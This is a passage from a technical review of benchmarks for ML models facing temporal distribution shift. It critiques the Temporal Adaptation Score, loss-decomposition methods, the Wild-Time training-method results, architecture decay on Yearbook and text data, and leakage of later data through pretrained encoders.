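The model's accuracy rises by four points from year 4 to year 5, but the oracle's rises by five. The apparent recovery comes from year 5 being easier, and the old model has not improved relative to the oracle.

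The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) summarizes the next n timestamps by dividing the model's average accuracy by the oracles' average:

$$\text{TAS}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t,t+k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t+k,t+k)}$$

The year-1 model's accuracy falls 12.5 points, from 90% on held-out year-1 examples to an average of 77.5% on the later years. The oracles average 88% on those years, so 2 of the 12.5 points are due to harder years and 10.5 to the model's age. The model's TAS is 77.5 / 88, or 88%.

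Iovine and colleagues also define two measures of how long a model remains usable. The Stability Horizon uses this ratio, and the Drift Horizon uses changes in raw accuracy.

Iovine and colleagues clip the ratio to 1 when an old model beats the oracle. This keeps the scale between 0 and 1 but discards random variation above 1. Suppose the true ratio is 1 in two years, and noise produces 1.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. The unclipped average is 1, but clipping each year first lowers it to 0.95. It is unclear when they clip, because they describe TAS as an average of the ratios but their formula divides one average by another.

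Wild-Time holds out only about 50 portraits per year for ID scores, so the measured accuracy of an oracle with a true accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 3 points. If an old model were exactly as accurate as the oracle, clipping each year's ratio would lower the average to about 98.6%. The seven methods tested average between 96.2% and 97.8% TAS on Yearbook, so clipping could account for a sizable part of the shortfall from 100%.

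### What the oracle shows on Yearbook and FMoW-Time

Iovine and colleagues use the years around 1970 to show what TAS adds. Their example model learns image features without labels and then trains a classifier designed for data streams. Its ID accuracy is about 99% and its accuracy on the following years is about 77%, but its TAS is about 90%. They conclude that much of the drop comes from harder portraits.

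The three figures imply an average oracle accuracy of about 77 / 0.90, or 86%. About 13 of the 22 lost points would then be due to harder years and 9 to the model's age. Difficulty makes up a much larger share of the loss here than in the mixed split, where harder examples account for 3.4 of the 18.5 points ERM loses.

The two results need not conflict, because the mixed-split average covers all the years to 2013, including easier ones. But a low oracle score doesn't prove that portraits are hard to classify. A model that learns from a stream may adjust slowly to new fashions, so its own accuracy on the current year falls too. TAS would count that fall as an effect of harder data.

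Iovine and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a two-dimensional map of image features in which male and female portraits are well separated for 1955 to 1964 and increasingly overlap afterwards. The overlap depends on the network that produced the features. If the features relied on hair length, the portraits would overlap once boys wore their hair long, even if other features still separated them well. ERM's score of 94.57% in the mixed split suggests that features separating the portraits well exist for most of the later years, unless memorization explains much of that score.

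The satellite results raise a different problem. In the following table, Synaptic Intelligence (SI) is a method similar to EWC, and A-GEM keeps a memory of old examples. MoCo refers to the pipeline that Iovine and colleagues examined around 1970. The last column divides OOD accuracy by TAS to approximate the oracles' average accuracy.

| Method | ID | OOD | TAS | Implied oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
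| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 33.6% |
| SI | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 33.5% |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 33.4% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 34.5% |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 35.7% |

MoCo has the highest ID accuracy but loses most of it on future images. TAS makes that weakness easy to see, although the OOD column already shows it.

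SI has the highest TAS, but fine-tuning is more accurate on future images. The rankings differ because TAS compares each method with its own oracle, which is the same method trained on data up to the test year. SI's oracles are less accurate than those of fine-tuning, so SI is compared with a lower baseline. A method can therefore raise its TAS by learning new data badly.

Using the same oracles for every method removes this advantage, but TAS then ranks the methods at any given cutoff exactly as their average OOD accuracy does, apart from ties caused by clipping. An accuracy table is therefore enough to choose between methods, though shared oracles still help judge how much of a drop a better method could recover.

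### How a weak oracle changes the result

Iovine and colleagues describe the oracle as the best performance achievable in a period, but the need for clipping shows that it isn't the best. Their ERM trains on one year at a time and averages about 32% ID accuracy on FMoW-Time, while Wild-Time's ERM trains on all images from 2002 to 2012 and reaches 58%. An early year may have as few as 1,338 training images for 62 categories.

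For a given model, a weaker oracle means a higher ratio. ERM trained on single years has an OOD accuracy of 25.7%, which is 74.6% of the achievable accuracy as measured by its own oracles. The ratio would be only 44% if the oracle were the 57.8% from Wild-Time's mixed split, although the test years are not the same. Wild-Time's pooled ERM scores 54.07% on future images, so it would exceed an oracle with 34% accuracy, and clipping the ratio would give it a perfect score despite its four-point drop in accuracy.

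The strength of the oracle also changes over time. The implied oracles in the table are mostly one to three points more accurate than the models' ID averages, probably because later oracles had more data rather than because later satellite images were easier. Every year from 2009 onward has more training images than any earlier year. From 2013, an oracle's training and held-out images can also show the same places. Both differences make the older models look more out of date than they are, so TAS can be too low as well as too high.

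An oracle trained on all the data through the test year would be stronger and closer to what a team gets by retraining. Its training set still grows with each test year, so the evaluator should also compare models trained on equal amounts of data. The evaluator should test the old model and the oracle on the same examples, because a difference between two test sets can look like an effect of the old model's age.

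TAS values from different tasks are not comparable. On Yearbook, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so a useless model would still have a TAS of about 53% against an oracle at 95%. On FMoW-Time it would be about 5%. Subtracting the guessing level from both accuracies corrects for this. In the example from around 1970, the ratio falls from 90% to

$$\frac{77-50}{86-50} = 75\%.$$

Averaging TAS over many cutoffs removes much of the information it adds to ID and OOD accuracy. Each diagonal entry of the drift matrix serves as the ID score for one cutoff and as an oracle score for earlier ones, so the average ID and oracle scores are nearly the same over a long series. On Yearbook, dividing a method's average OOD accuracy by its average ID accuracy gives its average TAS to within a point for all seven methods. Evaluators have to look at individual cutoffs to find out whether a particular period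 was hard.

### Finding out what changed

A strong oracle can show that a model is out of date, but the right remedy depends on what changed. Yao and colleagues plotted each label's share over time and found that it changed in every dataset, but they acknowledge that they did not separate covariate shift from concept drift.

The label plots show that label shares changed, but not how much this lowered accuracy. The effect is easy to estimate under pure label shift, where a fixed model's accuracy within each category stays the same and only the mix of categories changes. If $a_y$ is the ID accuracy for category $y$ and $q(y)$ is the category's share in the test period, the expected accuracy is $\sum_y q(y)\,a_y$.

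Suppose a model is right about 90% of headlines in one category and 60% in another, and the categories' shares change from 80% and 20% to an even split. That change alone lowers accuracy from 84% to 75%. If the model scores 70%, the remaining 5-point drop must come from a change within the categories. For MIMIC-Mortality, label shift alone can't explain any of the 18-point drop in AUC, because AUC does not depend on the share of patients who died.

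Changes in the inputs are harder to separate from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the observation that this relation can only be compared for inputs that occur in both samples. Their method, DISDE, therefore constructs a shared distribution S of inputs common to the old data P and the new data Q. With $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ as the model's expected loss on input x in each, the increase in loss is

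$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, half of a news classifier's old headlines are about BlackBerry phones and half are about tablets. Later, half are about tablets and half are about electric scooters.

| Topic | Error rate in old data | Error rate in new data |
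|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry phones | 10% | – |
| Tablets | 20% | 30% |
| Electric scooters | – | 50% |

The overall error rises from 15% to 40%. Only headlines about tablets occur in both periods, so they make up the shared distribution. Moving from all old headlines to those about tablets raises the error by 5 points, the changed relation between tablet headlines and their labels adds 10, and the unfamiliar scooter headlines add another 10.

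Real inputs rarely fall into such neat groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each old example x by π(x), the classifier's probability that x is new, and each new example by 1 − π(x). Examples that clearly belong to one period get little weight, and the weighted samples approximate the shared distribution.

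Each term suggests a different remedy. If the extra errors come from hard but familiar inputs, reweighting the old training data may be enough. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the model may need new labels or additional input variables. If the inputs are unfamiliar, the remedy is to collect more examples like them. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the accuracy of a model that predicts employment falls from 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, to 61% in Maryland. They also applied the decomposition to the WILDS satellite images to study why a method designed for distribution shift did no better than ERM.

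DISDE still needs to be used alongside an oracle. The model's 50% error on scooter headlines could be because its training data contained none, or because these headlines are ambiguous. An oracle error of 45% on the same headlines would suggest that they are ambiguous.

The method also becomes unreliable when the periods barely overlap. If a classifier can easily recognize old portraits by their photographic quality, very few examples are left to compare. Cai and colleagues' method can use network features instead of raw pixels, but the choice of features changes the answer. With features based on hair length, a change in hairstyles would count as a change in the relation, as in the earlier yearbook example.

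The distinction matters for benchmarks because methods that handle one kind of shift may fail on another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common, whereas existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on changes in the inputs. The study covers only tabular data, so whether this holds for images and text is an open question.

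Other researchers diagnose performance drops in more detail. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributes a drop to the separate causal mechanisms that generate the data, on the grounds that dividing it between changes in the inputs and changes in their relation to the labels is too coarse. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) identifies the input features responsible, and its tests include images with simulated hardware faults and tables with missing values. The correct answer is known in such tests, unlike with real changes over several years.

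An average can also hide opposite changes in different groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readmission model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The small difference could conceal a serious decline for some patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost more than a chosen amount of performance, separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If it detects such a group, it runs further tests to find a small set of variables that could explain the loss.

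SHIFT does not require a known causal graph, a requirement Singh and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice. But its second round flags a variable when the test fails to reject it as an explanation. With little data, the test will reject few candidates, so SHIFT may flag many irrelevant variables. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to identify the real cause.

The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in Wild-Time's hospital data would be difficult for both SHIFT and DISDE. SHIFT only considers groups that exist in both periods, and admissions with ICD-10 codes appear only after the switch. DISDE would attribute the extra errors on these admissions to unfamiliar inputs, even if the patients and treatments had not changed. An evaluator would first have to translate the codes into a common system and score the model again, then attribute any recovered accuracy to the change in coding.

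## Comparing training methods and architectures

The mixed split recovers most of the lost performance on five of the six Wild-Time tasks, but it requires data from the test period. A team with only past data can still change its training method or network architecture. Yao and colleagues compared ERM with twelve other training methods, and Holzinger and Colletti compared architectures.

### The training methods in Wild-Time

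Continual-learning methods train a network on data from one timestamp after another, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to later ones. Plain fine-tuning has no protection against forgetting, unlike EWC, Synaptic Intelligence (SI) and A-GEM. A-GEM adjusts each update so that the network still does well, on average, on 1,000 stored examples.

Invariant learning looks for patterns that hold in every domain, on the assumption that they will hold in the next one too. Besides CORAL and GroupDRO, the family includes IRM, which searches for one predictor that works well in all domains. Yao and colleagues also include mixup and LISA. Unlike mixup, LISA blends only examples with the same label. Yao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an invariance may last only for a limited period.

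A single year makes a poor domain because the data may not change from one year to the next. Yao and colleagues therefore slide a window of L timestamps along the training period and treat the data in each window as a domain. With T training timestamps, this gives T − L + 1 overlapping domains. They call the adapted methods CORAL-T, GroupDRO-T and IRM-T.

The settings they list don't always match this formula. They do for HuffPost, where four training years and two-year windows give three domains. For Yearbook, the training period is 40 or 41 years, depending on whether it includes 1970, so five-year windows should give 36 or 37 domains, but they list ten. If each window starts a year after the one before, ten windows cover only 14 years. The hospital data have two training timestamps, too few for the listed window length of three. It is therefore unclear how much of the training data these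 methods used.

Self-supervised methods first learn features from pictures without using the labels, then train with labels as usual. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, and SwAV trains it to put them in the same cluster. Yao and colleagues used these two methods only on the image datasets. Their last method, SWA, averages weights and adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

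### Results with a single split date

Under Eval-Fix, five different methods account for the best average OOD scores on the six tasks. No method beats ERM on more than three tasks, and none beats it on FMoW-Time. The results date from 2022 and reflect the networks of that time.

The following table shows the average OOD scores within the two largest families. The scores come from the paper's appendix, which differs slightly from the main results for a few methods.

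| Task | ERM | Continual learning (4 methods) | Invariant learning (5 methods) | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.3 | 63.8 | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 72.9 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| arXiv | 45.9 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 44.4 |

In Yao and colleagues' results, every continual-learning method beats every invariant-learning method on readmission and on arXiv, where the weakest continual-learning method scores 50.21% and the best invariant method 47.82%. The reverse is true on mortality, and the two families are practically level on HuffPost. These results contradict the paper's claim that continual learning does worse than invariant learning on every task except Yearbook.

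Most of the leads over ERM are small compared with the variation between training runs:

| Task | Best method | Lead over ERM, in points | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | SWA | 4.75 | 4.0 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | EWC | 5.07 | 2.0 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | CORAL-T | 5.09 | 5.4 |
| HuffPost | mixup | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| arXiv | EWC | 4.46 | 0.6 |

With three runs per method and most of the variance coming from one of the two methods compared, a lead must exceed roughly four standard errors to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the arXiv result does. ERM's accuracy on Yearbook has a standard deviation of 6.23 points between runs, so even if SWA's lead is real, each method would need about nine runs for the lead to reach twice its standard error. Choosing the best of ten or more methods also exaggerates the lead, because the top score is usually due partly to chance.

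The winner can also depend on which version of a method is tested. On HuffPost, the original IRM, which doesn't use time windows, scored 71.69%, higher than the winning score of 71.18% from mixup. On FMoW-Time, switching from overlapping to separate windows raised GroupDRO-T's score from 43.87% to 48.67% and IRM-T's from 45.00% to 49.67%. These differences are as large as many of the differences between methods.

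### Effective robustness

On FMoW-Time, fine-tuning is less accurate than ERM both in distribution (47.67% against 58.07%) and on future images (44.22% against 54.07%). Its accuracy drops by 3.5 points, slightly less than ERM's 4.0, so its lower score on future images is due to lower accuracy overall, not a larger decline over time.

Effective robustness separates these two things. It is a model's OOD performance beyond what its ID performance predicts:

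$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{OOD}(f) - \beta\big(\text{ID}(f)\big)$$

Here β(x) is the OOD score expected from an ordinary model with an ID score of x. To estimate it, an evaluator trains ordinary models of varying quality, for example with different sizes or amounts of data, and fits a curve to their ID and OOD scores. A method that improves both scores along this curve produces a better model but has no effective robustness.

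Wild-Time has too few ordinary models for such a curve. As a rough substitute, one can fit a straight line to all thirteen methods on FMoW-Time:

$$\text{OOD} \approx 1.6 + 0.91 \times \text{ID}$$

The correlation between ID and OOD scores is 0.99, and every method lies within about one point of the line. Fine-tuning is 0.7 points below it and ERM is 0.3 points below. IRM-T is the furthest from it, at 1.0 point above, but its OOD score varies by 1.18 points between runs. So the ID scores explain nearly all the differences in OOD score between methods on this task.

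A line fitted to the methods under test can't reveal an advantage that they all share. A small distance from the line is also weak evidence that a method improves robustness. When Yao and colleagues trained a model with ERM on only 30% of the data from each year, it scored 51.74% in distribution and 50.63% on future images. That result is two points above the line, although discarding data is not a robustness method.

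On arXiv, by contrast, fine-tuning and SWA have the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy of 51.42%, but fine-tuning scores 50.31% on future titles, about six points higher than SWA's 44.36%. Fine-tuning is 2.4 points less accurate than ERM in distribution but 4.4 points more accurate on future data.

Fine-tuning probably does well because it ends with the newest training data, so the titles from 2016 influence the model most. If so, ordinary training on just the last few years might do equally well, but Wild-Time doesn't include that comparison. The protections against forgetting in EWC, SI and A-GEM don't seem to help, since all three methods score within 0.1 points of plain fine-tuning.

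Fine-tuning's small drop on arXiv (1.1 points) also makes it look more robust than it is. The ID score is an average over ten training years, so a model that loses accuracy on the early years gets a lower ID score and a smaller drop. Comparing future accuracy with accuracy on the last training year would avoid this.

The amount of data each method is trained on can also change the ranking. When Iovine and colleagues reran the benchmark with ERM trained on one year at a time, fine-tuning did slightly better than ERM on future satellite images. On Yearbook, their seven methods' accuracy on the following years ranged from 87.2% to 92.8%. Most of that spread was already present in distribution, since each method's accuracy dropped by only 2.2 to 3.5 points on the later years.

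### Training budgets and failed runs

A fixed number of updates favors methods that learn quickly. The satellite models get 3,000 updates with 64 images each, or about two and a half passes through the training data. SimCLR and SwAV use half of these updates to learn without labels, and both end up about 11 points behind ERM in distribution. On Yearbook, they use 2,700 of the 3,000 updates to learn without labels, which leaves 300 with labels. The results therefore show how self-supervision performs when it replaces part of the labeled training, but not whether it would help if added to the full labeled training.

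Yao and colleagues also don't explain how many updates the continual-learning methods make on each year of data. They write that under Eval-Fix all methods draw examples uniformly from the whole training period. Fine-tuning would then be identical to ERM, but the two differ by ten points on FMoW-Time, so the continual-learning methods must go through the years in order.

Tuning was uneven as well. Yao and colleagues describe a grid search for every method but list default values for several, including the penalties in EWC and SI and the size of A-GEM's memory. For CORAL-T, GroupDRO-T and IRM-T on Yearbook, they list a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate for the other methods. This may be a misprint, since CORAL-T reaches 98.19% in distribution, which would be surprising at that rate.

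In the experiment with 30% of the training data, fine-tuning, EWC and A-GEM failed to learn the Yearbook task. Fine-tuning scored 46.29% in distribution and 52.00% on later portraits, about the level of guessing. EWC and A-GEM both scored exactly 45.50% in distribution in all three runs, probably because they gave every portrait the same label. ERM, trained on the same amount of data, reached 93.96% in distribution and 77.05% on later portraits, so a lack of data alone can't explain these failures.

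The size of the drop is a misleading measure of robustness when a model has learned nothing, because it has no learned performance to lose. The failed fine-tuning model did 5.7 points better on future data than in distribution, so this measure would rank it as the more robust one.

In the reduced-data test, every method scored below 17% in distribution on HuffPost, although about 12,000 headlines remained for training. Mixup beat ERM by 3.1 points on FMoW-Time, and all four continual-learning methods beat ERM on readmission and arXiv. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this test that ERM still outperforms the continual and invariant methods.

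Fine-tuning trails ERM by 7 to 10 points on FMoW-Time with each of three image networks and leads it by 3.5 to 4.5 points on arXiv with each of three language models, so the contrast between the two datasets isn't specific to one network. Replacing the weakest image network, ResNet18, with the strongest, a DenseNet, raised ERM's OOD accuracy by 6.1 points, more than any training method in the main results gained over ERM on any task.

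### Measuring the decay of network designs

Holzinger and Colletti use ordinary training throughout and vary the network. They summarize each network's drift matrix with three numbers:

$$\text{ID} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i} M_{ii}, \qquad \text{Future} = \operatorname*{mean}_{j>i} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{Decay} = \text{ID} - \text{Future}$$

For error metrics, where lower is better, decay is Future − ID. The invented five-year matrix has an ID score of 88.4%, a future score of 80.5% and a decay of 7.9 points.

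The future score gives the most weight to the earliest cutoffs, because they have the most later years. In the invented matrix, the model trained on year 1 accounts for four of the ten future cells. Holzinger and Colletti divide Yearbook into 104 yearly periods, and the first 26 cutoffs, which end in the early 1930s, account for 44% of the future cells. Only 732 portraits date from before 1930, so many of these networks trained on very little data. A team with decades of data can expect higher scores than these averages.

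They tested 21 networks on Yearbook, each with five random seeds. Twelve learned from the portraits alone and came from four families, in three sizes each:

- Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) treat the picture as a list of pixels, with no information about which ones are neighbors.
- Convolutional networks (CNNs) look for small local patterns anywhere in the picture.
- Residual networks (ResNets) are CNNs with shortcuts between layers, which make deeper networks easier to train.
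- Vision transformers (ViTs) divide the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

The other nine were pretrained image encoders. Holzinger and Colletti froze these encoders and trained only a linear classifier on their output. Training all 10,920 models in the Yearbook experiment took just 24 hours of GPU time because the networks and pictures are small.

### Results on Yearbook

The next table shows some of the networks. ID accuracy is the future score plus the decay. The last column shows the fraction of each network's accuracy above chance (50%) that remains on future data.

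| Network | ID accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay, in points | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 68% |
| ResNet, large | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 65% |
| CNN, small | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 67% |
| MLP, medium | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 | 64% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 69% |
| ViT, small | 74.2 | 64.6 | 9.6 | 60% |
| MLP, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 63% |
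| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

The convolutional networks do best in distribution but lose about twice as many points as the small MLP on future data. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate within a period are also the first to become outdated. They think convolutional networks pick out precise local details, which are the most closely tied to the training years.

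Holzinger and Colletti support this with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output. When they extended the training period from 1950 to 1970, the large CNN's focus moved from the cheeks and mouth to the eyes, while the MLP still used the whole picture, including the background. The maps show which parts of the picture the networks use, but not whether those parts become less useful later. Holzinger and Colletti call their study descriptive.

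A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. The small MLP is only 19 points above guessing in distribution, so it has less accuracy to lose than a CNN that is 43 points above. The large CNN keeps a slightly larger share of its accuracy above guessing than the small MLP does, and a much larger share than the frozen DINOv3 encoder.

Low decay therefore doesn't mean high future accuracy. The small MLP has the lowest decay of the 21 networks, but its accuracy on future years is 17 points below the large CNN's. (The paper's text gives 62.3% as the MLP's starting accuracy, but the results table lists this figure as its accuracy on future years.) Across the 21 networks, the correlation between ID and future accuracy is above 0.99, and a straight line predicts every future score to within two points. As with the satellite images in Wild-Time, there is little sign of effective robustness.

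Model size is also a problem for the explanation that a built-in preference for local patterns increases decay. The medium MLP has no such preference, yet it loses 12.7 points, more than the small CNN's 12.3. The small and medium MLPs differ in decay by 5.6 points, which is more than the difference between the large MLP and the large CNN. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their comparison doesn't fully separate network type from capacity.

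They also describe the frozen encoders as more stable, and on average these do lose fewer points than the CNNs. But their results for individual cutoffs depend on the year:

| Family | Future accuracy, trained through 1944 | Decay | Future accuracy, trained through 1978 | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.0 | 16.2 | 88.0 | −1.4 |
| CNN | 80.3 | 16.7 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
| ViT | 70.7 | 20.3 | 73.7 | −5.9 |
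| MLP | 70.0 | 12.4 | 79.0 | −4.8 |
| Frozen encoders | 67.2 | 21.4 | 70.6 | −4.4 |

With training data through 1944, the frozen encoders lose the most accuracy. Their low average decay seems to come largely from early cutoffs at which they had barely learned the task. At the 1978 cutoff, decay is negative for every family because portraits from that year were harder to classify than later ones. The ResNets and CNNs have the highest future accuracy at both cutoffs.

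The frozen encoders may also have been at a disadvantage, because the portraits are very small and the shared training settings may not have suited them. The results don't show how well the encoders would perform with larger pictures or separate tuning.

### Results on Amazon and arXiv

For text, each period had too few examples to train a language model from scratch, so Holzinger and Colletti fed every trained network the word representations of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Feed-forward networks average these representations and ignore word order, convolutional networks process short phrases, and recurrent networks and transformers process the whole sequence. They again tested three sizes of each, along with frozen encoders that have only a linear output layer.

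On Amazon, lower scores are better because the measure is the balanced squared error of the predicted star rating.

| Model | ID error | Future error | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Recurrent (BiGRU), small | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Recurrent (BiLSTM), medium | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Feed-forward, medium | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.077 |
| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
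| ModernBERT, frozen | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |

Recurrent networks decay fastest, but they still have a lower average error on future reviews than feed-forward networks. Holzinger and Colletti report that the best-fitting models end up among the worst, but this reversal appears only far into the future. It is clearest at the first cutoff, when the networks had been trained on only half a year of reviews. The recurrent networks then had an average future error of 1.101, compared with 0.993 for the feed-forward networks. By the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks had the lower error, at 0.794 compared with 0.817, and in 2020 the gap had widened to 0.723 compared with 0.802.

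A team that has several years of reviews and retrains regularly would therefore do better with a recurrent network or a transformer. The feed-forward network is worth considering only if the team has very little data and goes years without retraining.

On arXiv, the design of the trained networks hardly matters. They average 97% to 98% AUC over the seven subjects in distribution and lose 2.7 to 3.4 points on future papers. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa already represents the topic of a paper so well that no network gains an advantage. RoBERTa's training text also includes material written after many of the cutoffs, which may have made the future papers easier.

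The frozen encoders differ more. ModernBERT loses 2.5 points, while DeBERTa-v3 loses 6.5 and ELECTRA 7.3. DeBERTa-v3 had the lowest decay of any model on Amazon, so an encoder's stability on one task doesn't carry over to another.

Holzinger and Colletti list further limits. Their study covers three datasets, uses samples of the text collections, and has only seven categories for arXiv and a five-point rating for Amazon. They averaged over five seeds for the portraits and three for the texts, ran no significance tests, and advise readers to compare families rather than individual ranks. Their evidence shows that decay varies with the cutoff and the task. It supports their advice to trade ID accuracy for stability much less strongly, because the networks with the best ID scores usually also had the best future scores.

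### Methods that model change over time

Most methods in Wild-Time are designed to find patterns that stay stable across past data. Other researchers have tried to model the change itself and extrapolate it into the future. DRAIN and GI, the two methods that Helli and colleagues left out of their main comparison, both take this second approach. DRAIN uses a recurrent network to predict how a model's parameters will change from one period to the next. GI gives the network the date as an input and uses a loss function designed for change over time.

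Helli and colleagues pretrained their model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, on about 30.7 million artificial datasets. They generated each dataset with a structural causal model, a network of variables in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise. A second causal model takes time as input and changes the strength of a few of the links between variables.

In one test, groups of points move over time. Each model receives data from periods 0 to 3 and predicts periods 4 to 6. Ordinary TabPFN keeps its old boundary between the classes, although it also receives the dates. The new model moves the boundary in the direction of the trend, and its predictions become less confident further into the future.

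Its lead over the strongest existing methods is much larger on artificial data than on real data:

| OOD measure | Synthetic: best existing | Synthetic: new model | Real: best existing | Real: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from how often it is right. On the real datasets, the new model is somewhat more accurate and better calibrated, but the difference in AUC is well within the confidence intervals. It is slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN on in-distribution data (0.814 against 0.822), so its gain on future data doesn't just come from being a better model overall.

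Helli and colleagues chose three random split dates per dataset, which avoids Wild-Time's bias toward the harshest split. But their confidence intervals cover only differences between training runs. They used ten real datasets, and a different selection could change the average lead considerably. They also ran the comparison themselves, and the later rerun of Wild-Time by Iovine and colleagues doesn't include their model. Since the code and pretrained model are public, other researchers can test the model on datasets its developers did not choose.

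Helli and colleagues' new model would have looked far better if they had compared it only with Wild-Time's methods, and not with CatBoost or ordinary TabPFN. On the real datasets, ERM and SWA from Wild-Time reach an AUC of at most about 0.72, while CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, reaches 0.796. Helli and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data.

The same experiments include two simple controls that Wild-Time lacks. One gives an ordinary model the date as an extra input, and the other trains it only on the latest period.

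| CatBoost's AUC on future data | Synthetic datasets | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All periods, without dates | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| All periods, with dates | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| Latest period only | 0.684 | 0.752 |

Both controls, using the dates and discarding the older data, help a lot on the synthetic datasets. On the real datasets, using the dates makes almost no difference and discarding the older data hurts performance. That may be because the real datasets are small. The arXiv training data in Wild-Time include more than 120,000 titles from 2016 alone, so training only on recent titles could still match fine-tuning there.

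There was also no overall best method in larger tabular benchmarks, which cover other shifts besides time. Helli and colleagues summarize two of these, TableShift and Wild-Tab. TableShift compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks. Methods designed for distribution shift did not consistently beat boosted decision trees, and those that narrowed the gap between ID and OOD performance also reduced ID performance. Wild-Tab compared ten techniques on three regression datasets, and no specialized method consistently outperformed ERM.

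## Testing pretrained models on data newer than their training

A time split limits the labeled examples used to train a model on its task, but not the data used to pretrain it. Many classifiers now start from an encoder pretrained on a large collection of text or images, which can include material from well after the split date. The encoder may therefore have been pretrained on some of the test data, even though the split kept those data out of the labeled training set.

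In Wild-Time's HuffPost task, Yao and colleagues train on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and test on headlines from 2016 to 2018. They start from DistilBERT, a small language model released in 2019 and pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Wikipedia covers the news, so the pretraining data may already have included the people, products and events in the test headlines. A model pretrained on text about self-driving cars, for example, can more easily classify a headline about a Tesla crash as technology.

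The same problem affects other tests:

| Test | Task data for training | Test data | Pretrained part | Test years the encoder may know about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, Wild-Time | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | DistilBERT (2019) | All |
| arXiv, Wild-Time | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | DistilBERT (2019) | 2017–2019 at most |
| Amazon, Holzinger and Colletti | From 2014 | Through 2023 | RoBERTa (2019) | Through 2019 at most |
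| Yearbook, Holzinger and Colletti | From 1905 | Through 2013 | CLIP (2021), DINOv3 (2025) and others | All |

Wild-Time trained its yearbook network only on the portraits, so pretraining could not leak later data into it. But all nine encoders that Holzinger and Colletti froze for their Yearbook tests were released after the last portrait was taken. A release date gives only the latest possible date for the training data, which can be several years older.

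### What the test still measures

The part of the model that learns the task is trained only on old labels, so the test does measure how that part degrades on newer data. Suppose a team trains a linear classifier on CLIP's features using portraits through 1970. CLIP's training data probably included men with long hair from every decade, but the classifier learned how to weigh hair length only from the older portraits, so it can still fail on portraits from 1975.

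The HuffPost test fits a common situation, in which a company has labels through 2015, adopts a 2019 encoder, and wants to know whether it needs new labels for 2018. The test can't show how a system built in 2015 would have performed in 2018, because that system would have had an older encoder. It also can't show how today's system will perform in three years, when the encoder will be out of date too.

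The leak will usually make the drop in performance look too small. The mixed split doesn't reveal this, because the model trained on all years starts from the same encoder. Comparisons between encoders of different ages are also unfair, although a later release doesn't guarantee a smaller drop. On the Amazon reviews, ModernBERT from 2024 decayed more than the older DeBERTa-v3.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

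An obvious way to look for a leak is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its pretraining cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't separate a leak from ordinary aging. They used yes-or-no questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and compared each model's forecast P with the crowd's forecast c:

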